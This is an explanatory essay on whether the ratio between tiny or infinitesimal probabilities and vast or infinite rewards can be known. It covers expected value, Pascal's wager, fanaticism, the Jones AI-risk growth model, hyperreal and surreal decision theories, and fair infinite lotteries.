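# Infinitesimal Probabilities and Infinite Rewards: Can the Ratio Between Them Be Known?

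## Why does the ratio between a tiny probability and a vast reward matter?

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent ought to choose, has a standard method for evaluating gambles. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the largest sum. This works well for a card game or a household insurance policy. The result is harder to accept, and much harder to check, when a choice involves a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued in this way that a doubter should bet on the existence of God, because even a slim chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever a believer gives up on earth. Philosophers and economists now apply similar reasoning to human extinction. Some ask how much to spend on making it very slightly less likely, and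 others ask how large a risk of it would be worth taking for some great benefit. The answers depend on how the small number compares with the large one, and it is doubtful whether anyone can know that.

### Expected value and the break-even probability

The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin. Playing costs a dollar. Heads pays three dollars and tails pays nothing, so the player ends up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind. The expected value is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2. Refusing to play has an expected value of zero, so by this standard one should play. If the prize is only two dollars, playing also has an expected value of zero, and neither option is better.

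Suppose a player pays a cost c, win or lose, for a probability p of getting a reward V. The gamble's expected value is pV − c, so it is worth its cost when the ratio pV/c is above 1 and not when the ratio is below 1. The break-even probability, where the ratio is exactly 1, is c/V. The three-dollar coin bet has a ratio of 1.5 and a break-even probability of one third, which is less than a fair coin's one-half chance of winning.

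People have long tended to look at V and forget p. In their *Logic* of 1662, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained that lottery players like the idea of winning twenty thousand crowns for one but do not consider that losing may be thirty thousand times more probable than winning. On those figures the ratio is about two thirds, so the ticket is worth less than its price.

Now suppose the reward is a billion units and the cost is one. The break-even probability is one in a billion.

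| Probability of the reward | Expected reward | Ratio pV/c | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 10 | pay |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 1 | indifferent |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 | refuse |

All three probabilities seem practically zero, and the largest exceeds the smallest by less than one in a hundred million. An error that small would be harmless in the coin bet. Here it reverses the decision, because its effect depends on its size relative to the probability. A tenfold error in the reward would also reverse it.

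The further the ratio is from 1, the larger the error in an estimate can be without changing the verdict on the gamble. If the estimate may be wrong by a factor of k in either direction, the verdict is safe whenever the estimate is above k or below 1/k. We therefore only need to know whether the ratio is above or below 1, and defenders of very long shots often reply that the reward is so large that the answer is obvious.

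Their usual example is existential risk, which Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition is still disputed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. The stakes are very large under any version of the definition. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on how to choose under risk, quotes Bostrom's later argument that if there is even a one per cent chance of a future containing 10⁵² happy lives, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a percentage point is, in expectation, like saving a billion people a hundred billion times over.

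Multiplying those inputs gives 10³⁹ lives, not the quoted 10²⁰. The difference of nineteen powers of ten doesn't change the conclusion, since no cost that anyone would propose comes near either number. The vast reward leaves a large margin for error, but the error in a probability that nobody has measured can exceed it. The argument therefore also needs a reason to think that some actual project lowers the risk by a billionth of a percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and not by 10⁻⁶⁰, which would make the expected gain a ten-billionth of one life.

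### Must one multiply at all?

The ratio is decisive only for someone who judges options by expected value and measures V in units of value, which need not be lives or dollars. The usual axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, require an agent to maximise the expected value of some utility function, but that function need not be linear in lives or dollars. *Exceeding Expectations* points out that even if saving n lives is exactly n times as valuable as saving one, the axioms let an agent be as cautious or as adventurous about lives saved as she likes. Bostrom's conclusion requires the further assumption that an option's choiceworthiness rises in direct proportion to the good it does. The paper counts such conclusions about minuscule probabilities as a reason to doubt that assumption.

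Refusing to multiply also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹. If value is proportional to years, every exchange multiplies the expected value by 9.99, so each exchange and the whole series are improvements according to expected value theory.

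Most people would want to stop exchanging tickets at some point. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory that ranks such prospects must accept one of three unattractive positions. It can prefer the last ticket to the first, which commits it to what they call recklessness and others call fanaticism, the view that for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, a chance at some large enough good is better. It can refuse an exchange at some point, which lets a tiny increase in risk outweigh any increase in the payoff, however large. Or it can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who dislikes long shots therefore can't reject the arithmetic without accepting one of the other two positions. The theorem doesn't make the arithmetic usable either, because it doesn't help find p, which the devil's customer is told but people rarely are.

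### Running a small risk for a large gain

So far the gambler has accepted a small loss for a tiny chance of a vast good. In many other choices, the good result is likely and there is a tiny probability of disaster. Francis's *Summary*, which condenses Beckstead and Thomas's paper, gives the example of walking to the shops. A car might kill the walker, but it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper.

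Let G be the gain if all goes well and L the loss if the catastrophe happens, both measured against declining the gamble. The gain has probability 1 − p and the loss has probability p, so the rule is to accept if (1 − p)G exceeds pL. Solving for p gives a break-even probability of G/(G + L). If the loss is a million times the gain, the walker should go out only if the risk is below one in 1,000,001. When L is much larger than G, the threshold is very nearly G/L, and the rule is the lottery rule in reverse, because declining means giving up G to avoid a probability p of losing L.

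The same algebra applies to lotteries and extinction risks, but the consequences of a mistake differ. Someone who overrates the chance of winning a lottery wastes the price of a ticket and can learn from the mistake, while someone who underrates a risk of extinction may have no chance to correct it.

A modest change in the risk can also reverse the decision when the risk is not tiny. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) models a society that can use artificial intelligence to raise consumption by 10% a year, at a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, about six times yearly consumption per person. Another year of the technology is worth having as long as the growth rate divided by the risk exceeds that multiple. At a risk of 1% a year the ratio is 10 and the society goes ahead, but at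 2% the ratio is 5 and it should never start.

Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The society facing the 1% risk then runs the technology for 40 years, multiplying its consumption by 55 and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. The society facing 2% shuts the technology down at once. A twofold error in the risk is therefore enough to reverse the decision, whereas the billion-unit gamble needed a tenfold error to reverse it clearly. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and adds that reasonable uncertainty surely includes both.

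In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk, δ, incurred when society adopts the technology. With U₀ as welfare without the technology, U_AI as welfare if it succeeds, and the value of death set at zero, society should adopt it if U₀ < (1 − δ)U_AI. This is the same rule in different notation. The loss L is present welfare, U₀, the gain G is the improvement, U_AI − U₀, and the break-even risk is 1 − U₀/U_AI. The answer depends heavily on the size of the good outcome, which people may know as little about as they do about the risk.

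### Pascal's wager

An infinite reward seems to make all this estimating unnecessary. In the *Pensées*, a collection of notes that his friends published after his death, Pascal opens the relevant fragment by remarking that one added to infinity adds nothing, and that "The finite is annihilated in the presence of the infinite". He then approaches the wager through bets with finite prizes. If the chances are even and the stake is one life, a person might play for a prize of two lives and would have to play for three. These bets have the same ratios as the two-dollar and three-dollar coin bets, 1 and 1.5.

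But the prize is eternal happiness, and the even chances drop out of the argument. *Pascal's Wager* sets out the choice in the form that has become standard, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If God exists with probability p, wagering for God has the expected value ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p). By the usual convention, multiplying infinity by a positive real number or adding a finite number to it still gives infinity, so this expected value is infinite whether p is one half or one in a trillion. Wagering against God has the expected value f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. The break-even probability, c/V, shrinks towards zero as V grows, so it eventually falls below any positive real number.

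Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without the convention about multiplying infinity. Given any certain finite good, a reckless agent would rather have a probability p of some finite payoff y. An infinite payoff is better than y, so the same probability p of an infinite payoff must be at least as good as the chance of y, and hence better than the certain good. On very weak further assumptions, then, anyone who accepts this fanaticism about finite goods must also accept Pascal's preference.

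Because the size of p makes no difference in Pascal's argument, the argument also supports choices he did not intend it to support. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek, whose objection the encyclopedia entry recounts, consider someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins, or of going out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance of ending up a believer afterwards. If the size of the probability does not matter, Pascal has given no reason to prefer wagering for God outright to any of these plans. Hájek has offered reformulations that repair the argument by making the size of the probability matter, so that a lower chance of wagering for God means a lower expected value.

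The ratio can matter again if the probability is itself infinitesimal, that is, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The convention that gave the infinite sum covers only positive real numbers, so the product of an infinitesimal probability and an infinite reward might be infinite, finite or infinitesimal, depending on which infinitesimal and which infinity are multiplied. Pascal seems to have noticed this possibility, because he limits his claim to "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". Beckstead and Thomas likewise restrict their argument to probabilities that are real numbers.

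Another problem arises when one act carries both a chance of infinite gain and a chance of infinite loss. Suppose that worshipping one god might earn eternal bliss, but a jealous rival might punish it with eternal torment. If each outcome has a positive real probability, the expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Since ∞ + 1 = ∞, subtracting infinity from both sides as if it were an ordinary number would give 1 = 0. The rule for catastrophic gambles fails in the same way. If G and L are both infinite, then (1 − p)G and pL are both infinite for every real p strictly between 0 and 1, so the comparison gives the same result for a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe as for a near certainty.

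### Two senses of "infinite"

In ordinary speech, "infinite" often means very large and "infinitesimal" very small. A chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ is not strictly infinitesimal, because multiplying it by 10¹⁰⁰ gives 1, and no finite multiple of an infinitesimal reaches 1. Bostrom's 10⁵² lives are not infinite either, and at a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ they amount to less than one expected life. The ratio between such quantities always exists, and the difficulty is finding it. Pascal's mugging also uses them, in a thought experiment where a stranger demands money in return for a promised reward that is finite but as large as he likes.

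A quantity can be infinite in one unit and finite in the unit that matters. Jones considers a technology that immediately delivers infinite consumption. If utility has a ceiling, that consumption is worth only a finite amount. In one such case, with no improvement in life expectancy, the largest acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9% for growth of 10% a year to only 7.1% for infinite consumption. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, any risk of extinction below 100% would be acceptable.

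Beckstead and Thomas doubt that literal infinities can be left to theology. They argue that present knowledge of cosmology does not rule out infinite payoffs of various kinds, and they find it hard to maintain that human actions have exactly zero effect on their probability. Both senses therefore need examining. The literal one comes first because it is unclear whether the probability and the reward have a definite product in that sense.

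## Can an infinitesimal probability cancel an infinite reward?

The answer depends on the number system. If the reward is represented by the ordinary symbol ∞, multiplying it by any positive real probability gives infinity, but multiplying it by an infinitesimal probability has no agreed result. Several richer number systems define that second product, and in those systems an infinitesimal probability can cancel an infinite reward if it is small enough.

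### What the ordinary symbol cannot distinguish

In the extended real numbers, which add ∞ and −∞ to the real numbers, half of ∞ is still ∞. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only on heads therefore has the same expected reward as someone who wagers outright. Decision theorists call the coin-tosser's plan a mixed strategy because it leaves the choice between two options to chance.

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that every action is a mixed strategy, because whatever a person does, she has some chance of ending up wagering for God, even if she takes up devil worship to prevent it. If a rational person never gives that outcome probability zero, all her possible actions have infinite expected value, so expected value gives her no reason to choose one over another.

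The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties between infinite expected values by choosing the option with the highest probability of winning the prize. This rule excludes the coin toss, and it agrees with the obvious judgement that a 90% chance of an infinite reward is better than a 10% chance. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc. It also leaves some easy cases undecided. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) describes three bets on a fair coin that all pay an infinite amount on heads. On tails, the first pays nothing, the second pays 10,000 units and the third takes 10,000 units away. The second bet is plainly the best and the third the worst. But all three have an expected value of ∞ and the same probability of the infinite prize, so neither expected value nor Schlesinger's rule can rank them.

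Infinite rewards also undermine the usual reason for maximising expected value. That reason comes from the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, one of which is continuity. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that, for some real probability p, she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A is the reward, B is the price of a ticket and C is nothing, then p is the break-even probability, so continuity guarantees that a break-even probability exists.

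Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, imagine a dial that controls the chance of salvation in a gamble, with one dollar as the alternative. As the dial turns down from certainty, the gamble should at some point be worth exactly a dollar. If salvation is worth ∞, this never happens, because the gamble is better than the dollar at every positive real probability and worse at zero. The decision theorist Edward McClennen concluded that Pascal's argument undermines itself, since it applies a rule whose derivation fails when the reward is infinite.

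### One gamble worked through

The hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson put on a rigorous footing in the 1960s, avoid the trouble with multiplication. The usual construction represents each hyperreal number by an infinite sequence of real numbers. Let H be the number that the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, … represents. The sequence eventually overtakes any real number, so H is infinite. Its reciprocal, 1/H, corresponds to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, which falls below every positive real number without reaching zero, so 1/H is infinitesimal. Multiplying the two sequences term by term gives 1, 1, 1, 1, …, and hence H × 1/H = 1. (A further device, called an ultrafilter, settles which of two numbers is larger when neither sequence stays ahead of the other.)

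Suppose that a ticket costs 10 units and pays H units with probability p.

| Probability p | Expected reward pH | Ratio to the cost of 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/H² | 1/H, an infinitesimal | infinitesimal | refuse |
| 1/H | 1 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 10/H | 10 | 1 | indifferent |
| 1/√H | √H, an infinite number | infinite | pay |
| one in a trillion | H/10¹², an infinite number | infinite | pay |

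The break-even probability is c/V, as it is for finite gambles, and here it equals 10/H. So the ratio exists, and a buyer who knew both numbers could calculate it. But she would have to know them very precisely, because she should refuse the ticket at 9/H and buy it at 11/H, although these probabilities differ by less than any positive real number. The range of possible errors is also far wider than in a finite gamble, since 1/√H is infinitely many times as large as 1/H, which is infinitely many times as large as 1/H². Someone who knows only that the reward is infinite and the probability infinitesimal therefore knows nothing about the ratio.

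Pascal's claim about positive real probabilities therefore still holds. If the reward is finite and the probability is infinitesimal, the expected reward is infinitesimal, so the ticket is not worth even a penny. The answer depends on the particular reward and probability only when both are non-standard.

Mixed strategies no longer have the same expected value as outright ones. At a probability of 12/H, buying the ticket has an expected gain of 12 − 10 = 2, while tossing a coin to decide whether to buy it has an expected gain of 1. At 1/H, buying has an expected loss of 9 and tossing the coin has an expected loss of 4.5, so keeping the money is best because it loses nothing.

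### Pascal's "infinity of chances"

Pascal imagines a game with "an infinity of chances, of which one only would be for you", and claims that one should still play "if there were an infinity of an infinitely happy life to gain". Hájek and Jackson suggest that this is the first reference to infinitesimal probability.

Pascal was not obviously right about this game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* discusses the natural reading, on which the probability is 1/∞ and the reward is ∞. If ∞ can be treated as an ordinary number, their product is 1, and wagering for God has an expected value of about 1 + f₁, where f₁ is the value of having wagered for God if there is no God. This is not necessarily greater than f₃, the value of having wagered against God if there is none. Otherwise, the product is undefined, and Pascal's reasoning fails for that reason instead.

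Whether Pascal's claim holds depends on how we value the prize. Suppose the probability of winning is 1/H, where H is an infinite hyperreal number. If one infinitely happy life is worth H and an infinity of them is worth H × H, the expected reward is H, and Pascal is right. If the whole prize is worth only H, the expected reward is 1, which may well be less than the player gives up.

Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal’s Wager?*, argues that a decision theory must satisfy a condition of "harmony" before it can answer questions such as whether an infinitesimal probability can cancel an infinite reward. A number system is harmonious if each infinite number is the reciprocal of a particular infinitesimal and vice versa. The hyperreals meet this condition, but the extended real numbers do not, because they contain ∞ but no infinitesimals.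 Wenmackers concludes that a small enough infinitesimal probability can neutralise an infinite reward. She compares this to versions of the wager in which salvation has a very large finite value, where the argument's success also depends on the exact combination of probability and reward.

Graham Oppy's conclusion is more sceptical. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018), he first tries adding a single infinite number and a single infinitesimal to the ordinary numbers, and finds no good way to define their product. Infinity divided by infinity has no single value, because the whole numbers can be split into infinitely many equal groups with one member each, two each, or infinitely many each. If the infinitesimal is the reciprocal of infinity, then multiplying it by infinity is the same as dividing infinity by infinity, so the product has no single value either.

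In the richer systems, such as the hyperreals, the product does have a value. But Oppy points out that the verdict on the wager then depends on the exact numbers assigned to the probability and the reward, and that there is no reason to prefer one assignment over another. The philosopher Richard Gale held that an infinite number multiplied by an infinitesimal is infinitesimal, which would defeat the wager. Oppy replies that no coherent theory makes this true in every case, and the 1/√H ticket is a counterexample.

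Oppy's complaint about arbitrariness seems right about the wager, since neither Pascal's text nor the mathematics gives a reason to choose H over H². But his complaint does not show that the product is meaningless. Whether evidence could ever single out one infinitesimal probability is a separate question.

### Axioms for infinite rewards

The hyperreal calculation can guide action only if there is some reason to maximise the result. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, provides one by proving a hyperreal counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The counterpart keeps three of their axioms. First, an agent must be able to compare any two lotteries. Second, if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she must rank x at least as high as z. Third, her ranking of two lotteries must not change when each is mixed with the same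 third lottery in the same proportion.

Herzberg weakens only the continuity axiom. An agent who prefers salvation to ten dollars and ten dollars to nothing must still regard some chance of salvation as worse than the ten dollars, and some chance short of certainty as better, but either chance may be infinitesimal. If she values salvation at H and the money at 10 units, a chance of 1/H is low enough to be worse and 1/√H is high enough to be better. Under a technical condition, preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they match the ranking of lotteries by a hyperreal expected utility. The proof uses Robinson's transfer principle, by which a large class of statements that hold for the real numbers also hold for the hyperreals.

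This answers McClennen's objection, but it assumes that the agent already has definite preferences among lotteries with infinitesimal chances, which few people have. The theorem also leaves open how large an infinite number she should assign to salvation. Herzberg regards that freedom as harmless because the unit and zero of any utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales.

That reply works for a change of units but not for a change in the ratio. Multiplying every utility by H turns salvation from H into H² and the cost from 10 into 10H, so the break-even probability remains 10/H. But someone who values salvation at H² and the cost at 10 has a break-even probability of 10/H². She would buy some tickets that someone who values salvation at H would refuse, so they disagree about more than notation, yet the theorem represents both people's preferences equally well.

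Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, which John Conway invented in the 1970s. Conway defines each number by the numbers to its left and right. The infinite number ω is the simplest one greater than 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and 1/ω is the simplest one greater than 0 but less than 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The surreals include all the real numbers and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Herzberg had written that he was unsure how to prove a von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for surreal utilities. Chen and Rubio offer a proof for decisions with finitely many possible outcomes.

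Using ω makes it possible to evaluate several bets that can't be evaluated using ∞. The three coin bets have expected values of 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000, so they can be ranked in the obvious order. Infinite numbers can also be subtracted from one another, with ω − ω = 0. If a coin has a 90% chance of bringing infinite bliss and a 10% chance of bringing infinite torment, the bet is worth 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω. Its value was undefined in the older arithmetic.

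The rule for catastrophic gambles works again for the same reason. The largest acceptable risk is G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L is the loss. If both equal ω, the limit is one half. If the gain is ω and the loss is ω², the limit is 1/(1 + ω), which is infinitesimal, so no positive real risk of catastrophe is acceptable. If the gain is ω² and the loss is ω, every real risk below 1 is acceptable. Knowing only that the gain and the loss are both infinite doesn't determine which of these three answers is correct.

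Chen and Rubio also give a case in which an infinitesimal probability reverses a decision between rival gods. Zeus rewards his followers and damns everyone else, while Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. Apollo's reward is an infinite number so large that no finite multiple of Zeus's reward reaches it. An agent who gives Zeus a 50% chance of existing and Apollo a 10% chance should be an atheist, because Apollo's larger reward outweighs his lower probability. If her probability for Apollo falls to the reciprocal of his reward, that reward adds only 1 to the expected value of atheism, and she should follow Zeus.

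It is unclear what it would mean to have such a probability. Chen and Rubio describe a man, Blaise, who holds a ticket for salvation and will not sell it at any price. After receiving strong evidence that the ticket is fake, he will sell it for some finite sum but will not give it away. They infer that his probability for the ticket being genuine is now infinitesimal. If we accept this description, his selling price determines only the product of his probability and his reward. A price of 10 units is consistent with a reward of H at a probability of 10/H, and also with a reward of H² at a probability of 10/H².

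Chen and Rubio conclude that in the surreal version of Pascal's wager, the best choice depends on the agent's probabilities, so the argument is no longer independent of the evidence. Their theory also can't represent some devout people. They imagine Theresa, who gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4, expects a reward worth ω from whichever is real if she has wagered for him, and would not change sides for any amount of money. Under the theory, her refusal is rational. But if her two probabilities differed by only 1/ω, wagering for Odin would be better by just one unit, and a payment of two units from the cult of Ra would make switching the better choice. The theory can't represent a Theresa who would still refuse, because its continuity axiom requires every such trade to have a break-even probability, even if that probability is surreal. Chen and Rubio acknowledge this as a limitation.

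### Comparing rewards without giving them numbers

Paul Bartha tries to keep infinite value while avoiding the choice of an infinite number. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, replaces the utility of an outcome with its utility relative to another outcome, measured from a base point Z that is no better than either:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z)).

If A is worth 40, B is worth 20 and Z is worth 10, the utility of A relative to B, measured from Z, is (40 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 3. Changing the unit or the zero of the scale doesn't change this ratio. If A is a ticket's cost c, B is its prize V and Z is nothing, the ratio is c/V, the break-even probability.

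For infinite rewards, Bartha defines the ratio by preferences instead of division. The utility of A relative to B is infinite if the agent prefers every gamble with a positive real chance of A, and Z otherwise, to having B for certain. Pascal's bettor has this preference for salvation over worldly goods, and the definition describes it without mentioning any infinite quantity.

Bartha then measures every outcome in the wager against the best one, salvation. Salvation scores 1, and every worldly outcome scores 0. If God exists with probability q, wagering outright scores q, tossing a fair coin scores q/2 and wagering against God scores 0. Wagering outright scores highest, so Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule follows from a general theory that keeps the standard axioms except continuity. These scores don't distinguish among worldly goods, which all get 0, but an agent can recover the differences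 by taking a worldly outcome as the standard of comparison.

So Bartha removes the need for infinite numbers such as H or ω, though ∞ remains a possible value of a ratio. He can do so only because he restricts probabilities to real numbers. Oppy objects that this excludes infinitesimal probabilities by assumption, when they seem no worse than infinite utilities. For the hyperreal ticket, the ratio of the cost, 10, to the reward, H, is 10/H, which Bartha's method rounds to 0. This is harmless when the probability of winning is one in a trillion. But when the probability is 1/H, the choice depends on whether 1/H exceeds 10/H. It is smaller, but the method cannot show this because it has replaced 10/H with 0. Bartha's method therefore establishes that the break-even probability is below every positive real number, but cannot determine it more precisely.

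The problem returns even with real probabilities when two infinite rewards are compared. Bartha imagines two gods, Argle and Bargle. Argle offers an unending life in which every moment is finitely happy, and Bargle offers one in which every moment is infinitely happy. Suppose the agent would give up Argle's paradise for a gamble that offers any positive real probability of Bargle's and otherwise an ordinary finite life. Then she should wager for Bargle however improbable he is. Bartha thinks it more reasonable to treat the two paradises as equal when seen from earth, just as two very distant stars show no shift against each other when the earth moves. On that view, she should choose whichever god is more probable. Bartha gives no argument for the view and calls the question a matter of taste.

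### Could salvation be better by one?

Giving salvation a value such as H also faces a theological objection. In the hyperreals and surreals, H + 1 is greater than H, so a reward of H is not the best conceivable. That conflicts with Pascal's remark that one added to infinity adds nothing, and with his claim that if you gain, you gain all. Hájek argues that any reformulation faces a dilemma. If halving the value of salvation leaves it unchanged, wagering on a coin toss is as good as wagering outright. If halving reduces it, as with H, salvation falls infinitely far short of something better. He thought no value could stay the same under addition but change under multiplication.

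Hájek and Jackson report Michael Rota's reply that salvation might be the best thing possible for humans as they are, even if we can conceive of greater goods. Wenmackers replies that a larger number on the utility scale need not correspond to any state or reward. A thermometer can have markings above any temperature the room will reach. Bartha sides with Hájek against this sort of answer, finding it unfaithful to Pascal and asking why human utility should stop at an arbitrary number when something better is plainly available.

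Herzberg disputes the impossibility. He constructs an ordered set of values whose maximum stays the same when a finite number is added to it but shrinks when it is multiplied by a fraction. He proves an expected-utility theorem for this set, but it applies only under restrictive conditions, including that the agent is indifferent among all outcomes other than salvation. Such an agent wouldn't mind a cost of 10, so the theorem can't help someone who wants to know whether the ticket is worth buying. Herzberg also doubts that salvation has to be unimprovable, since a saved person would surely be happier if those she loved were saved too.

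Hájek's point is a strong objection to reading H into the *Pensées*, and Rota and Wenmackers soften it without making Pascal's infinity behave like H. But the objection matters much less for the ratio. At a probability of 1/H, raising the reward from H to H + 1 raises its expected value from 1 to 1 + 1/H, which could change the decision only if the ticket were already within an infinitesimal of breaking even. Raising the reward from H to 11H raises the expected value from 1 to 11, so a ticket priced at 10 units becomes worth buying.

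## Could evidence tell us which infinitesimal probability is the right one?

The ticket that costs 10 units and pays H is a bad buy at a probability of 1/H and a good one at 20/H, so a buyer needs a reason to choose one probability over the other. Philosophers have offered serious reasons for using infinitesimal probabilities, but most support only the claim that the probability is infinitesimal, not any particular value.

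### Why use an infinitesimal probability at all?

One reason is regularity, the principle that only impossible propositions get probability zero. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, states it as the rule that a rational agent gives a proposition zero credence, or degree of belief, only if she is certain it is false. He rejects the rule but describes the cases that make it attractive. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. For every whole number n, the vertical line through the exact centre lies inside a strip that takes up 1/n of the board, so the probability of hitting the line is less than 1/n. No positive real number is that small, yet the dart could hit the line. The same is true of a fair coin landing heads on every toss forever, and of the hypothesis that a physical constant has some exact value that no measurement has excluded.

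The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed in 1980 that credences in such cases should be infinitesimal. Lewis objected to zero because updating on evidence can never raise it. An agent who learns B replaces her credence in A with P(A and B)/P(B), which is zero or undefined if P(A) is zero. Easwaran replies that infinitesimals have almost the same defect. Dividing an infinitesimal by a positive real number gives another infinitesimal, so ordinary evidence can multiply the credence by a million without making it as large as any positive real number. Only evidence that itself had an infinitesimal probability could do that. He prefers to keep the zero and treat conditional probability as basic, so that the probability of A given B can have a value even when B has probability zero.

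The other main reason is fairness among infinitely many rivals. In a fair lottery with one ticket for every natural number, every ticket is equally likely to win. If each ticket had the same positive real probability, the probabilities of finitely many tickets would add up to more than 1. If each had probability zero, the usual rule for adding infinitely many probabilities would give a total of 0, although some ticket is sure to win. Giving each ticket the same infinitesimal probability avoids both results. A doubter who can imagine infinitely many gods, and has no reason to favour any of them, faces the same difficulty.

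Regularity alone wouldn't force her to use infinitesimals for a list of gods. She could give the first god a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, which are all positive real numbers. Every god's infinite reward would then have infinite expected value, as in Pascal's original argument. If she treats the gods alike, their probabilities become infinitesimal, and the product of probability and reward is again undetermined. Her evidence may not even settle whether to treat them alike. The points on a dartboard can't all have positive real probabilities, because mutually exclusive outcomes can all have them only if the outcomes fit in a list, and there are too many points for even an infinite list.

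### From a finite lottery to an infinite one

Wenmackers and Horsten (2013), in *Fair infinite lotteries*, build an infinite lottery's probabilities out of finite ones. In a lottery with n tickets, the probability that the winner is in a given set is the proportion of the n tickets in that set. As n runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on, these proportions form a sequence that represents a hyperreal number. For ticket 7, the sequence is six zeros followed by 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and so on. It matches the sequence for 1/H from the seventh place onwards, so ticket 7 has probability 1/H, as does every other ticket.

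For the even-numbered tickets, the sequence is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, .... It equals 1/2 in every even place and is less than 1/2 in every odd place. The number it represents depends on the ultrafilter, the rule that decides which sets of places count. The even-numbered tickets have a probability of exactly 1/2 if the even places count, and 1/2 − 1/(2H) if the odd places do.

*Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries* (Kremer 2014) discusses the worry that the probabilities are arbitrary because different ultrafilters determine different ones. Wenmackers and Horsten had answered that the differences are only infinitesimal, and gave the odd and even numbers as their example. That is true of their example but not of every set. One exception is the set of tickets whose numbers have an odd number of digits, which are 1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999 and so on. They make up about 91%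 of the first 999 tickets, about 9% of the first 9,999 and about 91% of the first 99,999, and the proportion continues to alternate this way. One ultrafilter gives this set a probability close to 10/11 and another gives it a probability close to 1/11, so people using them would disagree about some bets even if only pennies were at stake.

Even an infinitesimal difference in probability matters when the prize is infinite. A reward of H for an even-numbered winner has an expected value of H/2 under one ultrafilter and H/2 − 1/2 under another. The probability of a single ticket also depends on which series of finite lotteries is used to approximate the infinite one. If these lotteries have 2, 4, 6, … tickets instead of 1, 2, 3, …, each ticket has probability 1/(2H) instead of 1/H, so a ticket that pays H is worth half a unit instead of one. The description of the lottery doesn't favour either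 series.

### Distinctions that belief may not have

Easwaran's objection is that the hyperreals contain more detail than anyone's beliefs do. One illustration comes from Timothy Williamson. A fair coin is tossed once a second forever, and a second fair coin is tossed at the same rate, starting one second later. There are three events to compare: (1) the first coin always lands heads, (2) the first coin always lands heads after its first toss, and (3) the second coin always lands heads. Event 2 must be twice as probable as event 1, because it requires one head fewer. But event 3 seems exactly as probable as event 1, since both are endless runs of heads from a coin's first toss. Event 3 also seems exactly as probable as event 2, since the tosses happen at the same moments. If both judgements are right, the probability of event 1 equals twice itself, so it must be zero.

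Someone who uses hyperreal credences has to give up one of the two judgements. Ruth Weintraub, for example, holds that the second coin is more likely to land heads forever than the first. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, reply that the puzzle arises from numbering the tosses with the ordinary natural numbers. If the number of tosses is instead an infinite hyperreal whole number N, the probability of all heads is 1/2ᴺ, and leaving out a toss doubles it. This consistently models a very long run of tosses, but it requires a choice of N, and the story specifies only that the tosses go on forever.

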